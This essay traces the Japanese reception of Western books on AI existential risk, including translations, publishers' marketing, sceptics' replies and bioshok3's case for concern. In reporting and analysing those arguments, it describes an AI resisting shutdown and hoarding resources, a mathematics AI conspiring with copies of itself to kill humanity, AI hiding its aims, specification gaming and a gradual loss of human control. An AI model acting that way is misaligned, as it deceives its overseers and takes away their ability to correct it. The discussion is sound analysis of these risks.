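# How Japan received Western books on AI risk, from Superintelligence to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

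## The books, their argument and their Japanese editions

Japanese publishers have translated the main Western books whose authors argue that advanced AI could end humanity. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in English in 2014, and a Japanese edition followed in 2017. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, published *Life 3.0* in 2017, and the Japanese edition came out in 2019. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and a Japanese edition was out by April 2026.

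The books all discuss superintelligence (超知能), an intellect far better than the best humans in almost every field, and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Japanese writers usually call such warnings "AI threat theory" (AI脅威論), a term that also covers fears about lost jobs and weapons, so a writer who dismisses AI threat theory may be thinking of office jobs rather than Bostrom's arguments.

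### The shared argument

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) begins by comparing humans with gorillas. Humans dominate other animals because of their brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way.

The machines would not necessarily be kind, because intelligence and goals can vary independently. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. A system could be better at mathematics than every living mathematician and have no goal except proving the next theorem.

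Almost any goal also gives a system reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. A system built to prove theorems, for example, could prove more of them if it had more computers and stayed switched on. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a story, which their Japanese publisher, Hayakawa, summarised in the press release *The World Is Moving Just as This Book Says* (世界はこの本の通りに動いている, 2026). An AI developed to solve open problems in mathematics conspires with countless copies of itself on servers around the world, and in the end humanity dies. People use things the AI could use and might interfere with it, so it would have reason to kill them even if it didn't hate them.

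A system that can improve its own design becomes a better designer, so the next improvement may come sooner. Bostrom calls a runaway series of such improvements an intelligence explosion. If it happened fast enough, people would lose control of the system before they could correct a mistake in its goals. He therefore wants people to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, before an intelligence explosion begins.

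The argument works only if all its steps hold. People could still correct an indifferent machine if it improved slowly, and they would welcome a fast-improving one that had the right goals. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski rejects the conclusion, but in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) he described the argument as running on "a set of modest assumptions".

### Where the books part company

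Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with an unfinished fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl before any of them has worked out how to tame one. The book is analytical, and its early chapters examine the routes to superintelligence, the forms it might take and how quickly an intelligence explosion might happen. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) described the book as an exploration of AI's future and the risks it may pose to civilization.

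Tegmark's *Life 3.0* ranges more widely. It sets out a dozen possible futures, including a benevolent dictatorship run by an AI and a world in which an AI keeps people like zoo animals. The Publishers Weekly reviewer singled out the looming prospect of "recursive self-improvement" and the speculation about AI-based civilizations spanning galaxies, and called the book both "exhilarating" and "demoralizing".

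In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, according to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Their claim covers AI made with anything like present techniques, whichever company or country builds it. According to the British publisher's notice for the book, they therefore demand an immediate halt to development.

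A Japanese reader could accept everything in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which presents the problem as hard and worth studying, and still reject the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares call for.

### What Japanese readers already had

Japanese readers already had books on AI before Bostrom's was translated. In May 2016, eighteen months before the translation, Kyoto Prefectural Library compiled a reading list called *The World of Artificial Intelligence, Opening Up the Future* (未来を拓く“人工知能”の世界, 2016). Its introductory part has seven titles: four textbooks, two reference works and a popular book by Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. The more advanced part begins with manuals of deep learning, the technique behind the AI boom of those years. Another book by Matsuo, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Humans?* (人工知能は人間を超えるか), appears soon after. Readers were therefore already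 familiar with the question of machines overtaking people, and had met it through an engineer explaining a new technology.

The other familiar worry was job loss. In August 2017, three months before the Japanese edition of *Superintelligence*, Kodansha published *Jobs Vanish* (仕事消滅), a pocket-sized book by the management consultant Takahiro Suzuki (2017). Its blurb put the "job survival rate" at 51 per cent. Librarians classed the book under labour, and Bostrom's under artificial intelligence.

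The singularity (シンギュラリティ) is a predicted point at which machines outstrip humans and change becomes too fast to foresee. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea and dated it to 2045, a date that became a fixture of Japanese publishing. Kyoto University's notice for a book by one of its philosophers, Yasuo Deguchi, says "Singularity will come in 2045" and asks how people might become best friends with AI. Kurzweil's singularity is a mostly cheerful forecast, whereas Bostrom's argument is conditional and does not depend on any particular date. Readers who came to Bostrom through Kurzweil could easily mistake doubts about 2045 for a rebuttal of Bostrom.

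The most careful Japanese account of the debate from before the translation came from NIRA, a policy research institute. Shumpei Kumon (公文俊平) and Chiharu Hagi (羽木千晴) (2016), in *How Do People See AI?* (AIをどう見るか), began with a complaint that Japan, for all its technology, showed little will to lead the international discussion, and they wanted to know what that discussion contained. They took the answers that 192 scientists, writers and entrepreneurs had given in 2015 to the annual question of the website Edge: "What do you think about machines that think?" Members of the team divided up the essays and coded each one on four points:

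- the kind of AI the writer had in mind (weak, strong or "super")
- whether it would come about
- whether its effect on society would be good
- whether people should promote it, handle it cautiously or resist it

They agreed on the codes in a series of meetings, without checking them with the essayists. They counted anyone with two specialities twice, which brought the total to 219.

Of the 219 essayists, 35 per cent were optimistic and 13 per cent pessimistic. They split almost evenly on what to do, with 34 per cent favouring promotion and 31 per cent caution. The most common full set of answers, given by only 19 essayists, was that weak AI will come, will do good and deserves promotion. The optimists most often pictured a useful tool. Only 15 per cent of the essayists pictured superintelligence, and 44 per cent of those, fourteen or fifteen people, favoured caution. AI specialists and technology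 executives tended to be more positive than the rest.

Bostrom and Tegmark were among the essayists, both in the minority. But Kumon and Hagi wrote that a majority vote was a poor way to choose a policy, because the effects of AI on humanity could be large and irreversible.

The NIRA paper is a Japanese study of a mostly Western discussion, and it doesn't show what the Japanese public thought. Its coders described "super" AI as surpassing humans and possibly even having free will. Anyone who learned the concept from the paper could reply to Bostrom that machines have no will of their own, but his argument doesn't depend on free will. It requires only a system that is very good at pursuing whatever goal it has.

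### The translations

*Superintelligence* came out in Japanese in November 2017. The National Diet Library's entry for Bostrom (2017), *Superintelligence* (スーパーインテリジェンス), lists 717 pages, a price of 2,800 yen and a general readership. At least a dozen prefectural and city libraries, from Hokkaido to Nagoya, hold copies. This is decent evidence that the book was available to ordinary readers, but it doesn't show that many of them finished it.

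| Book | Translator | Japanese publisher | Date | Delay after the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Akira Kurahone | Nikkei | November 2017 | Just over three years |
| *Superintelligence*, reissue, first volume | Akira Kurahone | Nikkei BP | September 2025 | Eleven years |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yuko Sakurai | Hayakawa | April 2026 | Seven months |

*Life 3.0*, which came out between the other two books, took about two years to appear in Japanese. The wait shortened with each book, but three books are too few to prove a trend. Hayakawa advertised how early its edition was. Length must account for some of the difference, since Sakurai's translation is 288 pages, well under half the length of Kurahone's.

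Nikkei reissued Bostrom's book in September 2025, the month Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs in English. The publisher split the old translation into volumes, and the first, Bostrom (2025), *Superintelligence* (スーパーインテリジェンス), has 435 pages and costs 2,500 yen, nearly the 2017 price of the whole book. The chapters follow the same order, beginning with the fable of the sparrows. Nikkei had to update the author's biography because the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had directed at Oxford since 2005, had closed in 2024 and he had left the university.

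The Hayakawa book went through repeated printings between April and October 2026, when the publisher briefly cut the price of the e-book. One of the best-known rebuttals to such alarm about AI appeared in Japanese within weeks of it. On 27 April 2026 the publisher Soshisha released *The Society That Overrates AI* (AI過大評価社会), a translation of a sceptical book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, according to a review on the Asahi newspaper's book site.

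### How publishers sold them, and in what words

The English subtitle of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which could be the heading of a planning document. Nikkei replaced it with *Transcendent AI and the Fate of Humanity* (超絶AIと人類の命運), which drops the mention of strategies and adds 超絶, a showy word used to describe dazzling piano technique. Yet the blurb that Nikkei supplied to the book trade is restrained. It consists of a question about what will happen when an AI far more intelligent than humans appears, and an announcement that the much-discussed book is available in Japanese at last. The accompanying biography emphasizes Bostrom's work in physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic.

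The English-language marketing for *Superintelligence* was more forceful. The Future of Humanity Institute promoted the book with praise from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, followed by the passage about gorillas and the warning that a superintelligence could become very powerful. Oxford University Press used the same gorilla passage, in English, on its Japanese site for customers who wanted the original edition.

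Hayakawa, a publisher best known for mysteries and science fiction, was less restrained than Nikkei. It called the book *Build Superintelligent AI and Humanity Goes Extinct* (超知能AIをつくれば人類は絶滅する). The title is as blunt as the English one but more impersonal, because "everyone dies" is about people, including the reader, while 人類は絶滅する is about a species. Hayakawa's October publicity was more personal, paraphrasing the book as saying that every human on Earth would certainly die. By then Hayakawa was also presenting the story of the mathematical AI as a description that had anticipated reality. That is a notable choice for a publisher with a science fiction list, since the easiest way to dismiss the book is to call it science fiction.

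The two titles also use different words for superintelligence. In 2017 Nikkei spelled the English word phonetically, as スーパーインテリジェンス, which means little to a reader without English. By 2026 Hayakawa could put 超知能, literally "super-intellect", on a cover and expect people to understand it. That word was in print before either title. Kumon and Hagi used it in 2016 to summarise one of the Edge essays, although they labelled the category in their coding scheme with the single character 超 ("super") and the English word. Publishers usually make the final decision on titles, so the change is better evidence of what they thought readers would recognise than of what the translators preferred.

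The translation of "existential risk" never settled in the same way. Hayakawa used 人類存亡リスク, roughly the risk of humanity's survival or ruin, when mentioning a United Nations warning. *Is AI Really Dangerous?* (AIは本当に危険？, December 2026), a Nikkei BOOK Plus books column, uses a longer version of the same phrase (人類存亡にかかわるリスク) in its introduction and 人類滅亡リスク, the risk of humanity's downfall, in its summary. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review used 絶滅リスク, "extinction risk", in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？, 2026).

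These words differ slightly in meaning. Bostrom's concept includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential, a meaning that 存亡 leaves some room for but 絶滅 excludes. Few people writing in a hurry distinguish between the words. ASCII.jp's *Only 99 Yen Now! Hurry!!* (今だけ99円！急げ！！, 2026), a notice of the October price cut, gives the book's title with 滅亡 instead of 絶滅 in its headline, but gives it correctly in the article.

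By 2026 human extinction had become a selling point even for books that took a different line. Kodansha advertised an introduction to artificial general intelligence (AGI, 汎用人工知能), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person, under the headline *For People Who Think "AI Wipe Out Humanity? Don't Be Silly"* (「AIで人類滅亡？ そんなバカな」と思っている人へ), with recommendations from the brain scientist Kenichiro Mogi, the business writer Shu Yamaguchi and the AI engineer and politician Takahiro Anno. For another book, Kodansha's site ran a review by Aki Nakano, *Superintelligence Will Not Wipe Out Humanity* (超知能は人類を滅亡させない). The blurb denies the claim in Hayakawa's title, repeating it almost word for word, and calls on readers to redesign civilization.

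## The case against: Japanese sceptics

Japanese AI researchers were playing down the danger from superintelligence ten years before Kodansha put a denial in a blurb. The Japanese sceptics were responding to different people and ideas. The ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence answered Bostrom by name in 2016, more than a year before his book came out in Japanese. Toru Nishigaki, a scholar of information, argued against Kurzweil's singularity in 2018. A few years later Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at Keio University, criticised AI threat theory as a whole without mentioning Bostrom or Tegmark. The Asahi newspaper's reviewers came to the subject in 2026 through two other translated books.

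### Too remote to worry about

In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (人工知能と倫理), Yutaka Matsuo and eight co-authors (2016), including the science fiction novelist Satoshi Hase, set out the ethics committee's rough consensus. They cited the English edition of *Superintelligence* and a book by the television producer James Barrat on how AI might end the human era, and found in both the fear that an AI could rewrite itself and evolve beyond human control. They replied that nobody had a workable idea of how to build a self-improving machine with the technology of 2016, and that nearly all the specialists on the committee rejected the idea that AI posed a risk of its own.

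Colleagues abroad were just as impatient. Toby Walsh, editor of a leading AI journal, had given a talk that year called "Singularity may never be near". Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had complained in 2015 that people confuse intelligence with traits that humans evolved, such as the wish to survive or dominate others. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.

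Bostrom argues that almost any task gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, even if it has no evolved drives. Matsuo and colleagues came close to conceding this. They praised a paper in which Dario Amodei and others at Google classified the accidents that follow when designers give a system the wrong objective. They also praised work at Google DeepMind on what the press called an emergency stop button, a way to keep a system from learning to avoid interruption. They wrote that even a specialist would agree that such dangers could arise. In a footnote they added that Bostrom had made the same point with his paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns even people into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as it can.

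The committee therefore accepted that a machine might pursue a badly chosen goal and might learn to avoid the off switch. Self-improvement remained in dispute. Without it, the paperclip machine would probably cause an industrial accident that engineers could fix.

That was a reasonable position in 2016, but it is much harder to hold now. AI agents do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. In September 2026, 22 leading researchers published a paper through a Cambridge University programme, warning that if automated AI research set off an intelligence explosion, it could in the extreme case end in human extinction, as Kim Beom-su (2026) reported for the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Kim contrasted their warning with the view of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI does not run amok. Huang may be right, but specialists can no longer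 claim to have no idea how an explosion would begin. Bengio has changed his mind since 2015 and is now among the most prominent people warning about extinction.

Ng's comparison was weak even at the time. Mars would fill up over generations, in full view, and people could deal with overcrowding as it happened, whereas Bostrom worried about a change too fast to correct.

The committee thought the people who used AI were a more realistic danger than AI itself, and an earlier one. In July 2016 police in Dallas had killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. A Japanese television programme had shown a man in China who had fallen in love with Xiaoice, a chatbot with a female persona, and couldn't give it up. Matsuo and colleagues wondered what else such software could make people do, from buying things to committing crimes. These were good examples, and the worry about chatbots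 was well ahead of its time, but they don't answer Bostrom's argument. Because attention is limited, the committee could have been right to put the danger from people first, but its members didn't estimate how likely or how bad either danger was.

Japanese readers could find the same ranking in a translated textbook, *AI Ethics* (AIの倫理学) by Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna. He groups superintelligence with monsters and the apocalypse in an early chapter, and in the title of the last chapter he says that the real issue is the climate, "stupid".

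Matsuo presented deep learning as a key to understanding human intelligence, and did not mention danger, when he introduced Nishiyama, Matsuo and Kobayashi (2020), *The Relativization of Knowledge* (相対化する知性), a philosophical book he had written with a government official and an economist.

### A religious idea in technical dress

Nishigaki trained as an engineer and worked on computer systems at Hitachi and Stanford before becoming a professor. In *Principles of AI: The Rule of God and Human Freedom* (AI原論, 2018), he asked whether the intelligence AI researchers pursue is the practical ability to stay alive or access to absolute truth. According to Katsuya Yamamoto's chapter-by-chapter book review (書評), Nishigaki accuses believers in the singularity of confusing the two. They hope to create something that knows more than any human could by copying the human brain, but the brain is imperfect,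 and copying it doesn't guarantee anything better.

The accusation rests on a distinction between living things and machines. A machine follows rules set from outside, which an observer can in principle inspect. A living thing changes its own rules as it adapts to its surroundings, and it also changes how it changes them, which no outside observer can watch or predict. Nishigaki calls only living things autonomous. By his definition, every program follows rules set by someone else, however clever it is, and so does a network of specialised programs linked through the cloud, which he considered the most likely route to a general AI.

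Nishigaki disputed admirers' claim that a Google network that picked out cats in pictures had learned the concept of a cat. He argued that it had sorted images by appearance and that its sorting happened to match a human category. He gave the example of yellowtail, which Japanese supermarkets sell as *hamachi* if it is farmed and as *buri* if it is wild, a distinction no one could learn from looks alone. This was a fair criticism of an image classifier in 2018, but it doesn't apply to the language models of 2026, which learn from what people write about fish and can explain the difference when asked.

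Nishigaki traced the appeal of the singularity to monotheism. In his account, one God created the universe according to a rational plan, correct reasoning can recover the plan, and a chosen few have the right to interpret it. The doctrine of the Trinity then brought God and humans close enough for people to imagine crossing from one to the other. American business culture added the Calvinist idea that success in this world is a mark of salvation. Nishigaki called the singularity a new mystical story for the majority whom the new economy leaves poor. He also dwelt on how many leading computer scientists have Jewish ancestry, which has no bearing on whether their arguments are sound.

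This criticism is easy to make of Kurzweil, who sets a date for the singularity and hopes to upload minds. It is harder to make of Bostrom, because he expects a disaster if nobody prepares and the machine he describes doesn't need absolute truth. Even if his argument had religious origins, that wouldn't make it false.

The distinction between life and machinery is also of little help to an engineer who has to decide whether a system is safe to switch on. Nishigaki insisted only that an AI's rules can be read in principle, and he granted that reading them is difficult in practice.

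Nishigaki's warning about people has held up better. He feared that the owners of AI would present it as a kind of person and teach the public to treat it as an oracle. A program can't bear responsibility, and once human and machine decisions are mixed, nobody can tell who made a mistake. He wanted engineers to build "intelligence amplifiers" instead, machines that strengthen human abilities. Yamamoto agreed, and added that an oracle based on biased data could entrench existing prejudices.

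Nishigaki returned to the subject in May 2026 with *AI Anthropology* (AI人類学). According to the contents listed by the National Diet Library, the first chapter covers large language models and two topics from the second chapter of his 2018 book, computers modelled on the brain and the singularity hypothesis. A chapter on the causes of Japan's "digital defeat" follows, a topic that had no chapter in 2018. Kodansha advertises the book as a "third way" between simply affirming AI and rejecting it, which is close to his earlier idea of the intelligence amplifier. But the emphasis has shifted from whether machines can have minds, the subject of the first chapter in 2018, to whether chatbots will make people happy, the publisher's question for the new book.

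### Machines without goals of their own

Kurihara published *The True Nature of AI Threat Theory and the Coexistence of People and AI* (AI脅威論の正体と人とAIとの共生) in a journal of Japan's communications ministry in about 2021 to sort the fears one by one. He began with the word "intelligence", arguing that people who build an artificial satellite know what a satellite is, but nobody has a specification for intelligence, so the public fills the gap from science fiction films. He wrote that the AI of the day was still an extension of the pocket calculator.

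Kurihara then separated automatic machines from autonomous ones. A washing machine is automatic because its goal belongs to the people who made it. An autonomous system has its own goal and chooses its actions to suit the situation. Animals that learn count as autonomous because they can try out new behaviour and add to it, but insects barely do, since they mostly run through innate responses. Sony's robot dog AIBO doesn't count, however wilful it looks. Kurihara's "tool AI" (道具型AI) is automatic in this sense, and he saw autonomous AI (自律型AI) as the next generation.

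| Fear | Where Kurihara puts it | His explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Tool AI | People use a tool to take other people's work |
| Prejudiced decisions | Tool AI | The prejudice is in data that people produced |
| Sudden market crashes | Many tool AIs acting at once | Each works properly, but together they do something nobody planned |
| Killer robots | Autonomous AI | Several countries are already developing them |
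| Machines that turn on people | Appearances | People see a lifelike machine as conscious, then imagine that it means harm |

Bostrom's fear has no row of its own. The last one comes nearest, and Kurihara treated it as a mistake about appearances.

Kurihara didn't think tools were safe, however. If almost every share-trading program sells when prices drop sharply, and a few also sell when Twitter fills up with words like "disaster", a burst of gloomy posts can make those few sell, which lowers the price and makes all the others sell too. The market then collapses even though every program has followed its instructions. Such a crash is extremely hard to predict, because many complex programs are trading at high speed and the firms keep their algorithms secret. Kurihara asked readers to imagine the same thing happening with armed drones, and mentioned a swarm of 119 drones that a Chinese state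 company had shown in 2018.

This is a good argument against the comforting idea that a machine without a will of its own can't do much harm. Kurihara's definition of autonomy weakens that idea further. He counts a system as autonomous even if people gave it its goal, as long as it finds its own ways of reaching it, and Bostrom's argument requires no more autonomy than that. Kurihara insisted that such a system must never rewrite its goals, but in Bostrom's typical disaster the machine keeps its original goal and pursues it by means that nobody foresaw.

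Kurihara still wanted autonomous AI. He argued that systems that only learn from data cope badly with changing surroundings, and that a machine that lives among people has to respond to whatever comes up. He also saw an opportunity for Japan, which lagged far behind the United States and China in machine learning but not, in his view, in autonomy.

Kurihara's work on a new comic in the style of the late Osamu Tezuka shows most clearly what he meant by coexistence. Software generated plots, and a scriptwriter turned one into a story. The team found the coherent plots dull and the strange ones useful, because the strange ones gave them ideas. Kurihara sees coexistence as this kind of partnership, in which AI supports human creativity as well as saving effort. But he worried that a biased AI might change how people create without their noticing.

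Kurihara aimed for coexistence but gave no method for making a powerful autonomous system share that aim, so he left the alignment problem unsolved. The most practical form of control he could see was for AI to monitor AI, but he admitted that this leaves people less and less room to step in, which supports Bostrom's argument.

The comparison with a calculator soon became outdated. In April 2026, Kurihara (2026) introduced *AI Ethics*, a book he had edited, by writing that AI had surpassed human abilities in supporting advanced thought. He worried about young people's dependence on AI, politicians' silence about education, and autonomous weapons, which had been used in Ukraine after efforts at the United Nations to ban them. A contributor's notice, Hokkaido University's *New Book Coming Out Soon* (2026), describes the authors as members of the AI society's ethics board, so the body that answered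 Bostrom in 2016 was still setting out its own list of dangers ten years later. Meanwhile, AI companies had begun selling agents that choose their own steps towards a goal, which by Kurihara's definition are much closer to autonomous AI than to a washing machine.

Daisuke Okanohara, president of the AI company Preferred Networks, made a milder version of the objection in *Humans and AI* (ヒトとAI), published in July 2026. The book sold well, reaching 55,000 copies by the autumn. Writing in the Asahi, Osamu Sakura highlighted its claim that AI lacks emotions and any personal stake in what happens. Sakura was glad to feel some human dignity returning after AI's rapid advance. But a machine with no stake in anything is much like the indifferent machine Bostrom describes.

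### Overrated machines and powerful companies

By the summer of 2026, Japanese bookshops carried many books on AI. The columnist Ryo Uehara wrote in *AI and Imagination* (AIと想像力) that they ranged from business uses to the risk of human extinction. The Asahi's reviewers warmly reviewed two that attributed the problems with AI to companies and customers.

Eisaku Ide, a professor of public finance at Keio, reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's *The Society That Overrates AI* in August. Ide uses AI to check basic facts before turning to the statistics, and finds the convenience slightly eerie. He asked whether a more advanced AI might come to rule over humans, and took from the book that AI has no power to decide its own future. That future depends on the morals and good sense of the people who use it. He added that companies meanwhile sell quack products with little science behind them, sometimes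 with fatal results, and that some try to turn regulation into a barrier against competitors.

The complaint about quack products may well be right, but bad products are poor evidence about the best systems. Ide himself reported that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving. Ide's remark about AI's powerlessness repeats the argument about goals and has the same weakness. The trading programs in Kurihara's example crashed the market even though they had no power to decide its future.

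Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a 600-page account of OpenAI, came out in Japanese in July. Sachi Takaya, a sociologist at the University of Tokyo who studies migration, reviewed it for the Asahi the following September. She thought its main insight was that the AI industry is expanding like an empire. Companies extract data from the internet and pay workers in Africa and South America very little to label it. Their data centres consume land, power and water, including in Japan. Hao doesn't oppose AI itself, and she ends with projects that use it to revive minority languages. Takaya recommended the book to readers in Japan, which is investing heavily in AI for fear that it has fallen behind.

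All of this is compatible with what Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares, argue. According to Takaya, one of Hao's charges is that the companies postpone safety in favour of development, and anyone who fears losing control of AI would make the same charge. Hao disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the remedy, because she wants to redistribute power over AI and they want to stop its development.

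A sceptic could still argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies by advertising the strength of their products and justifying rules that only the largest firms can meet. Ide's remark about regulation hints at this argument. The suspicion is fair when a company warns of extinction while selling AI, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, because the ban they want would stop the largest firms too.

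## The case for: Japanese readers who took the warning seriously

Among the Japanese writers who took superintelligence seriously, some thought it could well end in human extinction, while others expected it to arrive and tried to work out how people could live alongside it.

### An anonymous essay for Japanese readers

*The Serious Risks Posed by AI and Their Historical Background* (AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景) is one of the most thorough Japanese statements of the case for worrying about AI. The X user bioshok3 (2024) self-published the document online on 30 January 2024, and it runs to more than 140 pages. Bostrom's and Tegmark's books had been on sale in Japanese for years, but bioshok3 complained that hardly anything in Japanese covered the background, the argument and the remedies together.

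The essay defines AI threat theory more narrowly than most Japanese writers do. For bioshok3, the term means only the argument that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, so points about office jobs don't answer it. The essay also distinguishes existential risk from extinction. It uses 存亡リスク for Bostrom's whole concept, which includes a permanent authoritarian dystopia and a collapse that civilization never recovers from, and 絶滅 for extinction alone. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions but spared the species would be neither.

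Some technical terms are explained in everyday Japanese. "Specification gaming", in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers never wanted, becomes 単純な点数主義, roughly "simple score-chasing". An AI that hides its real aims is described as "wearing a cat" (猫を被る), a common idiom for feigning innocence. Other terms stay in English, and one section discusses how to write "AI alignment" in Japanese.

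"Generative AI" was a buzzword in Japan in 2023, and bioshok3 worried that readers would dismiss talk of extinction as part of the same craze. About twenty pages of the essay therefore trace the idea's history. It appeared in newspapers in the late nineteenth century and in novels in the twentieth. In the 1990s, Bostrom and Yudkowsky took it up within transhumanism, a movement that hopes to improve human beings through technology, because AI was one way those hopes could fail. They worked on countermeasures in the 2000s and found allies in the 2010s in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

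This history shows that the worry predates ChatGPT. bioshok3 openly traces the field back to people who hoped to transcend human limits. That would have interested Nishigaki, who thought the singularity was a religious story. But neither the length of this history nor any religious roots are good evidence of whether the argument is right.

### Two routes to disaster

In the essay, bioshok3 takes the core argument from Bostrom and warns that a system with a flawed goal might also lie about what it is doing. Nobody can say in advance how such a system would defeat humanity, and bioshok3 compares this to Go, where AI beat the best human players with moves they had never imagined. The comparison makes defeat by an unforeseen move easy to picture, but it overstates what the machine could do, because a Go program can practise millions of complete games under fixed rules and there is no way to practise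 taking over the world like that.

The essay also describes a slower route, in which no AI attacks anyone. Many advanced systems interact and evolve, people find them harder to control, and eventually people have no part in important decisions. Nothing then guarantees that humans get the resources they need to live. They might die out because some industrial process made the environment unlivable for them.

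Japanese sceptics most often object that machines have no will, but the slow route doesn't require them to have one. That route is close to Kurihara's example of the stock market crash. Kurihara has since warned that people who rely too heavily on AI lose some of their ability to think, which would make it harder for them to take decisions back from it.

In a chapter on threats, bioshok3 combines each route with two ways a goal can go wrong, score-chasing and goal misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. An engineer who fixed the scoring would still face this second problem and, even after fixing both in a single system, would have to consider what thousands of such systems might do together.

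### How soon and how likely

Matsuo's committee had set the danger aside in 2016 partly because nobody knew how to build such a machine. To show that its arrival was getting closer, bioshok3 collected forecasts that had changed within a few years.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | AGI (median) | 2050s | 2031 |
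| AI researchers in an annual survey | Human-level AI (50 per cent chance) | 2060 | 2047 |
| Ajeya Cotra, analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy | AI as transformative as the agricultural revolution (median) | 2050 | 2040 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of deep learning | AGI | 20 to 50 years away | 5 to 20 years away |

The forecasters had all just watched the same language models improve, so their forecasts weren't independent. The forecasts also differed by more than a decade, but they all moved in the same direction, and nothing since 2024 suggests that was a mistake. By bioshok3's count, only about 400 of roughly 100,000 AI researchers worked on alignment.

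Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are much weaker evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at 10 per cent, higher than for any other cause he considered. Hinton also said about 10 per cent. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answers to questions about extinction ranged from 5 to 10 per cent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20 per cent chance that most people die and a further 26 per cent chance that most survive in a future nobody would want. Yudkowsky thought there was practically no chance of building a safe system, while LeCun thought the risk was negligible.

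These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Ord's includes futures in which people survive, and Christiano's total for bad outcomes is more than twice his figure for mass death. Several of the estimates also come from effective altruists or people close to them, so they are less independent than the length of the list suggests.

bioshok3 took the survey to mean that experts are divided. But a chart of 800 of the answers shows something slightly different: most of the experts gave some weight to outcomes ranging from extremely good to as bad as extinction. Many of them, in other words, were unsure themselves. That is a better reason for caution than a quarrel between two confident camps, one of which might simply be wrong.

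The essay's best argument, which doesn't depend on any particular number, is that societies usually adopt a technology first and fix its problems later, and this may not work with advanced AI. The modern seat belt came in 1951, 43 years after the Ford Model T, and drivers burned leaded petrol for decades before governments phased it out. People could correct those mistakes because they were still in charge. If they lost control of advanced AI, they might be unable to correct the mistake, and technical and political solutions can take decades to develop. So bioshok3 thinks it reasonable to start work now even if the danger is distant and fairly unlikely. Kumon and Hagi had reached a similar conclusion in 2016, when they argued that a majority of optimists shouldn't settle the policy.

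### Why bioshok3 didn't call for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares would later demand a worldwide halt, which bioshok3 thought unrealistic. If careful developers hold back, careless ones may get there first, so even careful developers have a reason to hurry. The essay likens this to humanity running through a minefield as fast as it can.

But a careful developer's victory helps only if that developer knows how to make the system safe, and bioshok3 saw little sign that anyone did. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it makes no difference who wins the race. The best reply is that a careful leader could use its lead to work on safety, if the lead were long enough and the developer were willing to give some of it up.

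About a third of the essay is on remedies, from alignment research to international control of the computing power that AI needs. Criticism gets less space. Logical objections to the risk take up about a page, while objections to longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority today) and effective altruists' replies take up about ten. bioshok3's division is odd for a Japanese readership, because Matsuo, Nishigaki and Kurihara had attacked claims about what machines are and can do, and did not object to concern for future generations. An earlier section on the limits of a superintelligence's abilities partly answers their objections.

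### Researchers who planned for coexistence

Hiroshi Yamakawa assumed that superintelligence was coming. A University of Tokyo publication list includes three papers he gave at a 2024 conference on robot ethics. One is about aligning a superintelligence's goals with the welfare of society, and another is about whether societies of digital life forms could last. He wrote the third, *Does Superintelligence Dream of Ethical Empowerment?*, with Yusuke Hayashi.

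Yamakawa also proposed a public "data income" with Yoshinori Okamoto, as a way to collect data on social norms and make alignment democratic. A machine that did exactly what its maker or user intended could still be a disaster for everyone else. A record of what the public wants would help with that problem, but it wouldn't make a powerful system follow it.

Hayashi and Okamoto joined Yamakawa in writing *Towards a Study of Post-Singularity Coexistence* (ポストシンギュラリティ共生学にむけて). Bostrom wanted people to solve the problem of control before an intelligence explosion, whereas this paper's title refers to the period after one. The word for coexistence, 共生, also means symbiosis in biology. Kurihara had used it for a partnership in which software gives a scriptwriter ideas. It is much harder to see what a superintelligence would gain from a partnership with people, and if it gained nothing, only its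 goals would protect people.

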